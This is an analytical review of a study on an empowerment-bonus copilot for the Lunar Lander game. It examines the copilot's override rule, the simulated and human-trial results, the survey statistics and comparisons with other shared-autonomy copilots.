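Reddy, Dragan and Levine gave their copilot a large reward for landing at the pad and a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen, and they penalized speed and tilt at every step. Du and colleagues built on the same system but mention only the landing part of the reward. If they kept the other terms, their copilot without empowerment was already penalized for speed and tilt, and the experiment measures what the empowerment bonus adds to those penalties.

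### How the copilot chooses a command

The copilot learns by deep Q-learning. A small neural network estimates the total future reward that would follow each of the six commands, with later rewards counting for less. After a command, the training program adjusts the network to bring its estimate for that command closer to the reward received plus the estimate for the best next command.

Besides the eight numbers, the network receives the pilot's commands. Reddy, Dragan and Levine supplied only the current command and reported that this worked better than a network with memory. Du and colleagues supplied the last 20, which cover 0.4 seconds of play at 50 steps per second.

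The copilot then applies Reddy, Dragan and Levine's override rule in three steps:

1. Subtract the lowest of the six estimates from all of them.
2. Keep every command that still has at least (1 − α) times the value of the best one.
3. Of those, execute the command most like the pilot's, with one point for the same main-engine setting and one for the same side-thruster setting.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the copilot tolerates. At 0 it always executes the command it rates best, and at 1 it passes on everything the pilot does. Here is an invented example, in which the lander is falling fast and the pilot presses left with the main engine off:

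| Command | Estimated value | Value above the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 4 | 2 |
| Right | 5 | 3 |
| Main engine and left | 7 | 5 |
| Main engine | 8 | 6 |
| Main engine and right | 10 | 8 |

With α at 0.5, a command needs at least 4 points in the last column. Three commands qualify, and the copilot executes "main engine and left", which adds braking and keeps the pilot's direction. With α at 0.2, a command needs at least 6.4 points, so only "main engine and right" qualifies, and the copilot reverses the pilot's steering.

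The tolerance is relative to the gap between the best and worst commands. If the estimates in the example ran from 100.0 to 100.8 instead of from 2 to 10, with the same relative spacing, the copilot would override the pilot in the same way, although the choice of command would make almost no difference. The copilot can therefore override a pilot in calm flight because of trivial differences between commands.

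Reddy, Dragan and Levine set α separately for each kind of simulated pilot, at values from 0.2 to 0.8. Du and colleagues do not report the value they used, which makes some of their results hard to interpret.

### The pilots and their landing rates

Du and colleagues took their simulated pilots from the earlier study as well. They first trained a full pilot that knows where the pad is. It landed successfully in 58.2% of games on its own, so the game is difficult even for an unimpaired program. The impaired pilots were:

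- **Noop**, which never fires a thruster.
- **Laggy**, which repeats its previous command with a probability of 85% at each step. It makes a fresh choice every 6.7 steps on average, or about every 0.13 seconds.
- **Noisy**, which gives a wrong command 30% of the time, such as down instead of up.
- **Sensor**, which fires the side thrusters toward the pad but never uses the main engine, and so cannot slow its fall.

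They trained two copilots with each pilot, one with the empowerment bonus and one without. Training lasted 500 games, so a copilot could pass through as many as 500,000 states. At ten random sequences per state, the variance proxy would then require five million simulated sequences. Each copilot then flew 100 test games with each pilot, and Du and colleagues averaged the results over ten random seeds. Their table gives the landing rate with the best copilot for each pilot:

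| Pilot | No copilot | No-empowerment copilot | Empowerment copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noop | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Laggy | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the bonus can increase controllability for these pilots, but this does not explain the Noop pilot's result. The Noop pilot gives no commands, so it cannot benefit from a craft that is easier to control, yet its landing rate rose from 5.9% to 9.7%. The copilot must have become better at flying by itself, and although it had no information about the pad, some of its landings happened to be between the flags. The same improvement could account for part of the gain with the other pilots.

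The Laggy pilot is the closest of the four to the person the method is meant for, someone who knows where to go but reacts too slowly. If the bonus works by giving slow pilots more room for error, it should help this pilot. Both copilots roughly tripled the Laggy pilot's landing rate, but the one with the bonus did slightly worse than the one without it. This result doesn't support the idea, though it doesn't refute it either, because people did gain from the bonus in the later trial.

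The Noisy pilot gained by far the most, partly because the baseline was so poor. Even the best no-empowerment copilot made this pilot worse than it was alone. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, however, raised their Noisy pilot from 15% to 24% using a copilot with no bonus and α set to 0.5. If Du and colleagues used one value of α for all four pilots, it may have suited the Laggy pilot but not the Noisy one. The bonus would then have made up for a poor choice of α, which a designer could have changed instead.

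### Better control or faster training?

The length of training could also explain the pattern. Reddy, Dragan and Levine trained their copilot for 236 games with the Laggy pilot, 604 with the Noisy pilot, 742 with no pilot and 800 with the Sensor pilot. If these numbers reflect how much practice each pairing needs, 500 games were enough for the Laggy pilot but too few for the other three cases, which are the only ones where the bonus helped.

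Early in training, a copilot rarely lands on the pad, so it receives the landing reward too seldom to learn much from it. The empowerment bonus arrives at every step and is higher when the craft still responds well to its thrusters, so it could speed up training without making the finished copilot any better.

Du and colleagues predicted that the bonus would produce a more useful assistant faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, so quicker training would confirm part of their hypothesis. It would also help in practice, because people cannot play thousands of games while a copilot learns. But it is a different benefit from giving the pilot more control. Training both copilots for several thousand games would distinguish the two benefits, since an advantage that comes only from faster training should shrink as the baseline catches up.

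### The best copilot and the missing error bars

Choosing the best copilot for each pilot can change the landing rate considerably. Reddy, Dragan and Levine published a full cross-evaluation of four copilots, one trained alone and the others with the Sensor, Laggy and Noisy pilots. With no pilot, the copilots landed 2%, 18%, 0% and 10% of the time, respectively, for an average of 7.5%, compared with 18% for the best one.

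Du and colleagues made this choice for both kinds of copilot, so it does not obviously favour either. However, the results do not show how well each copilot works with a pilot it did not train with, which a new user would want to know.

The search for a good empowerment weight is less fair to the baseline, which has no such weight to adjust. Du and colleagues tried values of c_emp from 0.00001 to 10 and found that 0.001 worked best. If they tried each power of ten, they tested seven values. Even if all seven were equally good, the highest score would typically exceed the average by about 1.35 standard deviations by chance. Testing newly trained copilots in fresh games would remove this advantage, but the paper does not mention a separate test.

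The table has no error bars, so it is hard to judge how much luck affected the results. Each entry is based on 1,000 test games, so chance within the games is a small problem, but differences between training runs are probably a larger one. Reddy, Dragan and Levine found an average reward of 8 for the Laggy pilot and its copilot, with a standard error of 30 over ten seeds.

If landing rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of 2.2 points. The Noop pilot's gain of 3.8 points could then easily be due to chance, while the Sensor pilot's gain of 8 points probably is not, and the Noisy pilot's gain of 22.2 points almost certainly is not. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the Sensor result becomes doubtful too. Only the Noisy pilot's gain is too large to attribute to chance under most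 reasonable assumptions about variation between runs, but it also depends most on a weak baseline.

### Does this copilot know the goal?

The lander copilot can learn to infer the pilot's goal by connecting the landing reward with the pilot's last 20 commands. Du and colleagues' statement on their project page that "the agent has no information about their goal" therefore fits the gridworld assistant better than the lander copilot.

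One reviewer called the copilot a mixture of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance, a combination that Du and colleagues had listed as future work. The reviewer asked why the reward included landing if the copilot was not such a mixture. Du and colleagues replied that the copilot has no explicit list of candidate goals, and that without the landing reward it might prevent landing altogether. In the paper, they call inferring the goal from the pilot's input "incredibly challenging".

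Unlike the textbook form of goal inference, the empowerment copilot doesn't need a list of candidate goals. This is an advantage, but the no-empowerment copilot doesn't need a list either, so the advantage doesn't come from the bonus. Both copilots also need feedback during training on whether they landed in the right place. The game can provide this automatically, but outside a game the user would have to. Reddy, Dragan and Levine suggest that the user could indicate success or failure once per trial.

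Judging by the landing rates, Du and colleagues' trained copilots seem to have learned very little about the goal from the pilots' commands. The Sensor pilot's commands do little except point toward the pad, while the Noop pilot's commands contain no information about it. A copilot that can infer the goal should therefore land much more often with the Sensor pilot. With the bonus, the landing rates were 10.8% with the Sensor pilot and 9.7% with the Noop pilot. Without it, the Sensor pilot did worse than the Noop pilot (2.8% against 5.9%).

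In Reddy, Dragan and Levine's cross-evaluation, the copilot trained with the Sensor pilot, without an empowerment bonus, landed 46% of the time with that pilot and 18% with no pilot. In their main results, however, the Sensor pilot with a copilot landed only 6% of the time, so performance with this pilot varies greatly with the training conditions.

The comparison isn't conclusive, because a copilot can understand the Sensor pilot's commands and still crash if α is set so that it obeys them too often. Reddy, Dragan and Levine found that α = 0 worked best for this pilot, so the copilot used its commands as information but never simply obeyed them. A more direct test would be to replace the 20 remembered commands with commands from a different game and see whether the landing rate falls, or to train a copilot with a reward for landing safely anywhere. Du and colleagues report neither test.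 Their lander results therefore cannot show how well empowerment works without goal information, though the copilot may have used less of that information than its design allowed.

### Why a large bonus makes the copilot hover

Increasing c_emp generally made the copilot focus more on stabilizing the craft, until the craft hovered instead of landing. Because of the override rule, a bonus meant to preserve the pilot's control can remove it.

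In an invented example, the craft is just above the pad and the pilot cuts the main engine to touch down. With a small bonus, the copilot estimates 80 for cutting the engine, 70 for firing it and 20 for a side thruster that would tip the craft over. With α at 0.5, it lets the pilot land. A larger c_emp increases the bonus for staying in the air, adding 200 to the estimate for firing the engine and 100 to the estimate for the side thruster, which keeps the craft up for a shorter time. The estimates become 80, 270 and 120. Cutting the engine now has the lowest estimate and only firing it passes the rule, so the copilot fires the engine every time the pilot tries to land.

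A craft can hover until time runs out because, as the Farama Foundation notes, its fuel is infinite. Du and colleagues penalize exceeding the time limit, but this is a weak deterrent. With a typical discount of 1% per step, a penalty of 100 that is 1,000 steps away counts as only 0.004. The eight numbers that describe the craft also do not include the time remaining, so the copilot cannot respond as the limit approaches.

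The best weight, 0.001, is hard to interpret without knowing the units of the bonus. At this weight, the bonus over a full game of 1,000 steps adds up to the average variance of the end positions. If Du and colleagues measured position on a scale from −1 to 1, this variance cannot exceed 1, and the total bonus would be tiny compared with the landing reward of 100. If they measured it in pixels, the bonus could be thousands of times larger. The units should be in the released code. They matter for the main result because a negligible bonus would make it more likely that the gains came from chance or differences in tuning.

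One reviewer said the weight c_emp seemed critical and asked Du and colleagues to explain more thoroughly how it affects the copilot's behaviour. They report the range they searched and the best value, but not the landing rates for the other values. A designer applying the method to another machine therefore can't tell whether a weight ten times too large would prevent a few landings or make the copilot hover.

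Tests with simulated pilots also miss some of the harm caused by overriding a pilot's commands. Reddy, Dragan and Levine point out that people steer by watching what their commands do, and their input gets worse if the copilot keeps ignoring it. The Laggy and Noisy pilots respond to the craft's position and motion by fixed rules, so they never become confused or give up when a command has no effect. A copilot that lands well with them by taking over could do considerably worse with a person.

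## Twenty people fly with the copilot

After the simulations, Du and colleagues tested their copilots with 20 human players. The players were 11 men and 9 women aged 21 to 49, with an average age of 25.

Each player learned the rules and played 25 practice games to get used to the controls and the scoring. They then played 50 games with one copilot and 50 with the other, and rated both in a survey. If every game had lasted the full 20 seconds, the 125 games would have taken about 42 minutes.

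People get better with practice, which would favour whichever copilot came second. Du and colleagues counterbalanced the order to cancel this advantage, so some players began with the empowerment copilot and others with the no-empowerment copilot. They did not tell the players how the copilots differed, so nobody could rate one higher for being the new method.

Both copilots had trained for 500 games with the Laggy pilot, and they kept training while the person played. They differed only in the empowerment term, which had a weight of 0.001, the value that had worked best with simulated pilots. The human trial is a fairer test of the term than the simulations, because if that weight had scored well in simulation by luck, there would be no reason to expect it to score well again with people.

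### Landing rates

Players landed successfully in 17% of games with the no-empowerment copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot. The standard deviations across players were 9 and 7 percentage points, respectively. In 50 games, the average player therefore landed eight more times with the empowerment copilot.

Du and colleagues compared the rates with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference between each player's two landing rates is large relative to how much that difference varies between players. With p < 0.0001, a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two copilots were equally good for people in general. The paper gives no confidence interval, but a rough one can be calculated from the standard deviations. If a player's rate with one copilot is unrelated to their rate with the other, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 11 to 21 points. If good players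 do well with both, the interval is narrower.

Du (2023), in *Human-Centric Reward Design*, a doctoral dissertation, reprints the same landing rates and survey results without adding any participants.

The gain is surprising because the two kinds of copilot did about equally well with the Laggy pilot (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it). With people, the empowerment copilot did almost as well as it had with the Laggy pilot, while the other copilot's landing rate fell by more than half. The comparison is loose, because the simulated figures come from the best copilot for each pilot, which may not be the one trained with the Laggy pilot. Still, it suggests that the bonus may make a copilot less dependent on the pilot it trained with. Keeping the craft slow and level helps almost any pilot, but a copilot without the bonus may have learned to rely on patterns in the Laggy pilot's commands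 that are missing from people's commands.

### Twenty players but perhaps only two trained copilots

The t-test accounts for differences between players but not for differences between training runs. Du and colleagues do not say whether they trained a separate pair of copilots for each player or gave everyone copies of the same pair to start with. Copies would be the natural choice, since pretraining takes 500 games and every player could use the result. If they did use copies, the study compares one copilot trained with the bonus to one trained without it, and either could have been unusually good or bad by chance.

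If landing rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the gap between two single copilots would have a standard deviation of about 7 points even if the bonus did nothing. A 16-point gap would then be fairly strong evidence for the bonus. If the standard deviation between runs is 10 points, the gap's standard deviation would be about 14, and a 16-point gap could easily arise by chance. The experimenters would need to train several copilots of each kind and divide them among the players, because recruiting 200 players instead of 20 would not reduce the variation between training runs.

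This is probably the most serious statistical doubt about the main result, and a sentence about how many copilots were pretrained could settle it.

### The survey

Players rated their agreement with seven statements about each copilot, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases each statement and gives its average ratings and the p-value of a paired t-test, before and after correction for the number of tests.

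| Statement | Empowerment copilot | No-empowerment copilot | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could control the lander's motion well enough. | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot frequently replaced good commands of mine. | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot gave me too little help. | 3 | 3.45 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| The copilot gave me too much help. | 3.15 | 3.95 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
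| The copilot got better as I played. | 6.25 | 5.75 | 0.096 | 0.672 |
| The copilot made some of the task easier. | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| I performed better because of the copilot. | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

The correction is necessary because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. With a threshold of p < 0.05, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The Bonferroni correction brings this back to 5% at most by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. (For the last statement, 7 × 0.032 is 0.224 and not the printed 0.21, but this makes no difference to the conclusion.)

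After the correction, only one difference remains significant. Players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier.

All seven differences favour the empowerment copilot, including the three statements where a lower rating is better. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same 20 people answered every question, and someone who landed more often with one copilot would probably rate it more favourably on everything. If the copilots were equally good, all seven differences would point the same way less than 2% of the time, but only if the statements were independent.

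### Did players feel more in control?

The first survey statement matters most for the theory, because the bonus is supposed to increase the person's control. It also has the largest difference of the seven, at 1.1 points. But the correction raises its p-value from 0.025 to 0.175, so Du and colleagues report that the difference in perceived control was not significant.

A large average difference can have an unimpressive p-value if the difference varies widely from person to person. Estimated from the p-values, the standard deviation of the difference between a player's two ratings was about 2 points for control and about 1 point for whether the copilot made the task easier. Most players found the game at least somewhat easier with the empowerment copilot, but they disagreed much more about whether it left them in control.

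The Bonferroni correction is strict, and Du and colleagues could have avoided it by naming felt control as their main question before the study. They could then have tested it alone and reported p = 0.025. But they do not describe such a plan, and choosing the main question after seeing the answers would defeat the purpose of the correction. Players may well have felt more in control, but 20 people were too few to establish it. With 30 people, the same average difference and spread would have passed the corrected test.

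Players rated the empowerment copilot less favorably on overriding. On average, they agreed slightly that it often overrode useful controls (4.5, where 4 is neutral), and they agreed more strongly about the no-empowerment copilot (5.35). But they tended to disagree that the empowerment copilot gave too much assistance (3.15). Many players seem to have accepted the interference because the copilot helped them land.

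### Which copilot did players prefer?

Participants also responded to two statements that compared the copilots directly, one about preferring the empowerment copilot's assistance and the other about being more successful with it. Du and colleagues combined the answers, which averaged 4.9 with a standard deviation of 2. The most common answer was 7, a strong preference for the empowerment copilot.

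Although 7 was the most common answer, the average was only 4.9, so a fair number of players must have been neutral or preferred the other copilot. Du and colleagues do not test whether the average differs from the neutral value of 4. A t-test on the published figures gives p = 0.06, but rounding in the standard deviation could put the result on either side of the usual threshold. The survey therefore gives only moderate support for a general preference, even though the average player landed almost twice as often with the empowerment copilot.

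The two statements also had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.96. This statistic measures how consistently people answer questions meant to capture the same thing, and its maximum is 1. For two questions with equal variance, 0.96 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. Players who felt more successful with a copilot almost always preferred it, so the preference ratings add little to the success ratings. We can't tell from them whether anyone valued having more control apart from landing more often.

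### More stability and less sideways control

Du and colleagues report, based on players' comments, that the empowerment copilot generally made the lander more stable but slowed it down and gave people less control over the left and right thrusters. Most players could still steer the lander to the pad. The no-empowerment copilot did not stabilize the craft consistently, and it sometimes took over and flew away from the goal.

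Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with four sample flights. In one flight without the bonus, the copilot swings the lander left while the player tries to go right. In the other, it fails to slow the craft enough, and the lander hits the ground too fast to land on its legs. The two flights with the bonus show a slower descent and a correction when the craft approaches the pad from an awkward angle. These flights were selected as examples, so they show what could happen with each copilot but not how often it did.

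Players rated their control higher with a copilot that restricted their steering. The survey asked about control over the lander's movement, which a copilot can increase even while it reduces the player's control over the thrusters. Suppose a player wants to drift gently to the right and presses the right key ten times. One copilot passes on nine of the commands, and the craft tips over and falls. Another passes on only four and uses the main engine to keep the craft level, so it drifts to the right as the player intended.

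A player who wants a quick sideways correction could have the opposite experience, because the second copilot may block the command that would tilt the craft far enough. This could be one reason the ratings of control varied so much. It is also consistent with the variance proxy, which does not measure whether the copilot passes on the person's commands.

Du and colleagues regard the stabilization as a benefit of their method because nobody programmed it explicitly. Earlier shared-control systems often relied on hand-built aids. Virtual fixtures, for example, guide or restrict a machine's motion as a ruler guides a pencil, and potential fields steer it away from obstacles and toward targets. A designer has to work out such aids separately for each task. If a general bonus produces useful stabilization by itself, it could save that work.

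The study did not include a hand-built stabilizer, so its results don't show whether the empowerment bonus works as well as one. A simple comparison would be a copilot with a larger penalty for speed and tilt and everything else the same. If that copilot also reached 33%, the gain would come from stability, and the bonus would be one of several ways to get it. The bonus might still be useful for a machine whose designer does not know what stable behaviour looks like, but a lander is a poor example because it obviously should stay upright and come down slowly.

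### How much did the player's skill matter?

The spread of the landing rates is a clue to how the player and the copilot divided the work. The following calculation is not from Du and colleagues, but it uses only their published averages and standard deviations.

Suppose that every player had exactly the same one-in-three chance of landing in each game with the empowerment copilot. Their results would still differ by luck, just as people who each toss a coin 50 times get different numbers of heads. The standard deviation of the landing rate would be

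√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.333 × 0.667/50) = 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. The reported standard deviation was 7 points. Luck alone could therefore account for nearly all the variation, and players may hardly have differed in how well they could land with this copilot.

With the no-empowerment copilot, players' landing rates had a reported standard deviation of 9 points. Luck alone would produce only 5.3 points at a landing rate of 17%, and the difference is too large to be a coincidence. Some players were therefore better at landing with this copilot than others. After removing the part due to luck, their underlying landing rates had a standard deviation of about 7 points.

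One explanation is that the empowerment copilot did much of the flying, so the player's reaction speed and precision mattered less. Everyone can see the flags, so if the player's main job is to indicate a direction, most people will do it about equally well. The comments about stability and restricted steering support this explanation.

The calculation doesn't prove it, however. With 20 players, the standard deviation is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 10 points. The upper end would allow real differences of nearly 8 points between players, as much as with the other copilot. The formula also assumes that one game does not affect the next, although people improve, get tired and have streaks.

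The explanation also wouldn't mean that the player was unnecessary. The best empowerment copilot landed only 9.7% of the time with the Noop pilot, compared with 33% with people, which suggests that people supplied information the copilot needed. Testing the players' own copilots with no input in some games would have measured this contribution directly.

It matters which explanation is right because the method is supposed to keep the person in charge. On their project page, Du and colleagues present it as increasing the person's own ability to control the craft. That description is harder to apply to a copilot that does nearly all the flying while the person indicates the destination, though a beginner may want such a copilot.

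### Did the copilots learn from their players?

Du and colleagues write that the empowerment copilot could learn alongside each player in real time. A reviewer of their paper doubted that the study supports this. The copilots had already trained for 500 games with the Laggy pilot, and the reviewer asked whether they learned anything in only 50 games with a person. The reviewer suggested comparing the pretrained copilots with those that had trained further with people, and later noted that Du and colleagues had not addressed these questions in their response.

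The doubt is reasonable, because a copilot gets clear information about where the player was heading only when a game ends in a landing. In 50 games, the average player landed 8 or 9 times with the no-empowerment copilot and 16 or 17 times with the empowerment copilot. The copilots were based on the method in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which adjusts the network only between games because adjusting it after every step can make the controls lag. If Du and colleagues did the same, each copilot had at most 49 rounds of adjustment that could affect a later game with the same player.

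Players agreed that the copilots got better, with average ratings of 6.25 for the empowerment copilot and 5.75 for the other. But the players were also getting better at the game and learning what to expect from the copilot, so it was very hard for them to tell whether a smoother landing was due to a better copilot or to their own practice.

The existing recordings could show whether the teams improved. For each copilot, the 20 players' first ten games could be compared with their last ten, giving 200 games in each set. At a landing rate of around 33%, this comparison would reliably detect an improvement of 15 percentage points. To test whether the copilot's learning caused any improvement, some players would have to fly with a copilot that had stopped learning after pretraining. The introductory page of Du and colleagues' released code mentions no data from the participants.

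Whether the copilots learned from people matters little for the main result. If both trained with a simulated pilot instead, the one with the bonus still worked better for human players. That would be convenient for designers, who could train a copilot before anyone used it. But the study would then provide no evidence about adapting to an individual, which would be the reason to train with a person at the controls.

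### What one copilot may have taught the players

Counterbalancing cancels the effect of practice if players learn the same things from both copilots, but these players may not have. Someone who spends 50 games with a copilot that keeps taking over might start pressing keys harder and longer, or give up on fine control, and keep doing so with the second copilot. Someone who starts with the steadier copilot might learn to steer gently and then crash after switching to the other one.

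After watching the video of Du and colleagues' study, the same reviewer wondered how it affected people's later play when the copilot took over and crashed. They also warned that an aggressive assistant may change the behaviour of the person it assists.

Du and colleagues do not give separate results for the two orders. They could check for this problem by comparing only each player's first 50 assisted games, before any contact with the other copilot. With ten players in each group and the same averages and standard deviations, the 16-point gap would still have a p-value of about 0.0003. The sample is large enough for this check unless most of the gap comes from the second half of the session.

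### Would players have done better alone?

The largest gap in the design is that no one played test games without a copilot. Du and colleagues explain why people find the game difficult on their own but do not report how often the participants landed unaided. The 25 practice games would give at best a rough estimate of that rate, because the players were still learning the controls.

Without this figure, the result has two very different interpretations. If unaided players would have landed 5% of the time, both copilots helped and the bonus made the help much more effective. If they would have landed 30% of the time, the no-empowerment copilot seriously hurt their performance and the bonus mainly reversed the damage. The second interpretation is plausible because, in the simulations, the Noisy pilot landed less often with the best no-empowerment copilot than it did alone, and the human players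 complained that this kind of copilot took over and flew away from the goal.

The earlier experiment in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* did include unaided play, and its 12 players were more successful with a copilot than without one. A copilot of this kind can therefore help people without an empowerment bonus. The 2020 study trained its copilots differently, though, so this result doesn't show that its no-empowerment copilot helped players.

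The study also did not include a copilot that explicitly estimated which landing site the player wanted. Du and colleagues compared empowerment with that kind of goal inference only in the gridworld, with a simulated person, so the human results are not evidence that empowerment assists people better than goal inference does.

### The failures and the players

Du and colleagues report how often players landed but not what happened in the other games. A lander can crash, fly off the screen, come down outside the flags or run out of time, and all of these count equally as failures, though they would be very different for a real aircraft. A copilot that replaced crashes with harmless hovering would be a considerable improvement even if the landing rate stayed the same. The earlier study reported that its copilot also reduced catastrophic failures, so separate figures would have been possible.

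The missing breakdown might have shown an advantage or a weakness of the bonus. The empowerment copilot tends to slow the craft down, which should prevent some crashes, but too large a bonus makes a copilot hover instead of landing. A smaller bonus might have worked better if many of the 67% of games without a landing ended in hovering, or a larger one if most ended in crashes.

The participants also differed from some of the people the method is meant for. Du and colleagues mention elder care and prosthetics as possible applications, and call for safety procedures and strict certification before real-world use. No participant was over 49, and Du and colleagues do not report that any had a motor impairment. A person with a tremor gives a different pattern of commands from a healthy beginner, and someone who uses a device every day has far more than 50 attempts to get used to it. Daily users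 might come to rely on the extra stability, or find the restricted steering increasingly annoying as their skill improved.

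## Other copilots on the same game and on real machines

Du and colleagues' empowerment copilot raised players' landing rate from 17% to 33%, but they compared it only with the same copilot without the empowerment bonus. Other groups have given people Lunar Lander copilots with no empowerment term, and in two of those studies players landed about nine times out of ten. The rates can't be compared directly, but the studies help answer whether a plain reward for stable flight would have worked as well and how much of the flying the person still does, which the 2020 trial left open.

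### Copilots that learn from a reward

In the 2018 trial reported in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 12 people played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot. The copilot had first trained without a pilot, then continued training on each player's games. The tolerance α was 0.6 while a player pressed a key and dropped to 0 when the player pressed nothing, which gave the copilot control of the craft.

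All 12 players landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. The assisted players also landed more often than the copilot did by itself, evidently because they supplied the destination, but they crashed more often than it did.

The players said the copilot was good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and that it slowed the descent by stabilizing the craft too aggressively. Du and colleagues' players said much the same about stability and slowness with the empowerment copilot. The 2018 copilot had no empowerment bonus, only penalties for speed and tilt, so slow, stable flight is not in itself evidence that a copilot uses empowerment.

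The copilot in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020) adds a correction to the player's command. This requires continuous controls, which let a thruster fire at any strength. If the player asks for 30% thrust and the copilot adds 25%, the craft gets 55%.

Their copilot learns to make the smallest corrections that keep its total reward above a chosen threshold. The reward penalizes crashing, leaving the screen and using fuel, favours slow, upright flight, and does not depend on the flags. During training, the weight on this reward rises while the total is below the threshold. Once the total is high enough, the weight falls and the copilot prioritizes small corrections. The designer has to choose the threshold but not the weight, whereas Du and colleagues had to find a good empowerment weight by trial and error. The penalty on corrections also discourages the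 copilot from taking over, which the empowerment bonus does not do directly.

Schaff and Walter trained their copilot with neural networks that imitated nine human novices. These simulated pilots landed 0.3% of the time and crashed 99.6% of the time. Training lasted 100 million steps, at least 200 times as many as were possible in the 500 games Du and colleagues used for training.

Sixteen new players then flew with this copilot and with a placebo that left their commands unchanged. With the copilot they landed 90% of the time on average, and every player improved significantly. Without further training, the copilot also helped them in a second game, where they had to fly to a random point in the air.

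This is a cleaner test of help without goal information than the 2020 lander trial, because nothing in the copilot's reward depended on where the player wanted to go. It also comes close to the comparison that trial lacked, with a copilot rewarded only for slow, upright flight. The result suggests that such a reward can be enough to help beginners land reliably. It doesn't show that the reward would match the empowerment bonus under equal conditions, since continuous controls and much longer training could explain much of the 90%.

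The simulated pilots would have been a very misleading guide to this result. People could find the pad when the copilot kept them from crashing. The same copilot cut the imitation pilots' crash rate from 99.6% to 1.5%, but they still failed to reach the pad and landed only 0.3% of the time.

### Copilots that learn from expert flights

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, trained a copilot without any reward or pilot. They trained an expert program that was given the landing pad's position, recorded 10 million of its steps from successful flights, and deleted the pad's position from the recordings. The copilot learned from these recordings which commands an expert gives in each state of the craft, across all possible destinations.

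It does this with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise. For each command from the player, the copilot

1. adds a set amount of noise to the command, and
2. removes noise step by step, moving the command toward those an expert might give in the same state.

The amount of noise determines how much of the player's intention the copilot preserves. Suppose experts in some state steer either firmly left or firmly right, depending on where the pad is, and the player steers weakly left. A little noise hides how weak the player's command is but not its direction, so the copilot steers firmly left. With a lot of noise, the direction is lost too, and the copilot is as likely to steer right as left. In a simple navigation task with two goals, Yoneda and colleagues found that at the highest noise settings the paths split evenly between the goals, although the pilot always wanted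 the left one.

Seventeen people played ten test games alone and ten with this copilot. They landed in 3 of the 170 games played alone (1.76%) and 55 of the 170 played with the copilot (32.35%). The crash rate fell from 98% to 61%.

The 32% landing rate is close to Du and colleagues' 33%, but the players may have contributed much less to it. In simulation, the diffusion copilot landed 27% of the time with a pilot that gave no commands. If the human trial used the same noise setting, the players added only about 5 percentage points, which could be chance with this number of games. They also crashed about three times as often as the pilot that gave no commands (61% against 19%). Du and colleagues' empowerment copilot landed at most 9.7% of the time without commands, so the players' input seems to have mattered more in their trial.

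McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (interventional diffusion assistance), combined the same type of copilot with a rule for when to use it. At every step, the system estimates how well an expert could be expected to do after the player's command and after the copilot's, for each possible landing site. It overrides the player only if the copilot's command is better for every site.

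Here is an invented example with three sites. Each cell gives the expected reward after the player's command and then after the copilot's:

| Situation | Left site | Centre site | Right site | Executed command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight, player steers left | 80 / 60 | 70 / 75 | 50 / 80 | Player's |
| Craft about to tip over | 10 / 60 | 15 / 70 | 10 / 65 | Copilot's |

In level flight, the copilot's command is better for two of the landing sites, but the player may want the left one, so the copilot doesn't override the player's command. When the craft is about to tip over, the player's command is bad wherever they want to land.

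Like empowerment, this rule does not commit to a single goal, but unlike empowerment, it needs a set of possible goals and an estimate of how useful each command is for reaching them. It also gives the copilot no incentive to keep the craft in the air when the player wants to land, because landing counts toward a command's value.

A longer list of goals makes the rule less likely to intervene, because a single improbable site for which the player's command is slightly better can block an intervention. In a simulated arm task, performance fell slightly as the number of possible goals grew. The rule also doesn't account for the size of an improvement, so it can override a player for a trivial one if it holds for every site.

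Eight beginners each played 90 games alone, 90 with the standard diffusion copilot and 90 with IDA, without being told which was which. McMahan and colleagues report every outcome, which Du and colleagues did not:

| Outcome | Alone | Standard copilot | IDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed between the flags | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed or left the screen | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
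| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The standard copilot prevented more crashes than IDA, but more than a quarter of its games ended with the craft in the wrong place or still in the air. IDA nearly eliminated both failures but had a few more crashes. The landing rate alone would not show this tradeoff, which matters a good deal when the machine is expensive.

Only eight people played, but the differences were consistent. McMahan and colleagues report p < 0.01 for IDA against each alternative on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences in each player's results. With eight players, a two-sided version of this test can only fall below 0.01 if all eight did better with IDA. The paper labels the spread in its results as standard errors, but this must be a mistake, because the 16.8 points given for unaided landings is larger than any standard error that eight landing rates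 averaging 14% could produce. It is probably a standard deviation, in which case some players were far better than others on their own.

Players also rated IDA above the standard copilot for ease, how much control they felt, and how much they thought their inputs affected the craft's path. On the last question, IDA scored about as well as flying alone. This is better evidence of preserved control than the 2020 survey, in which the difference in felt control was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

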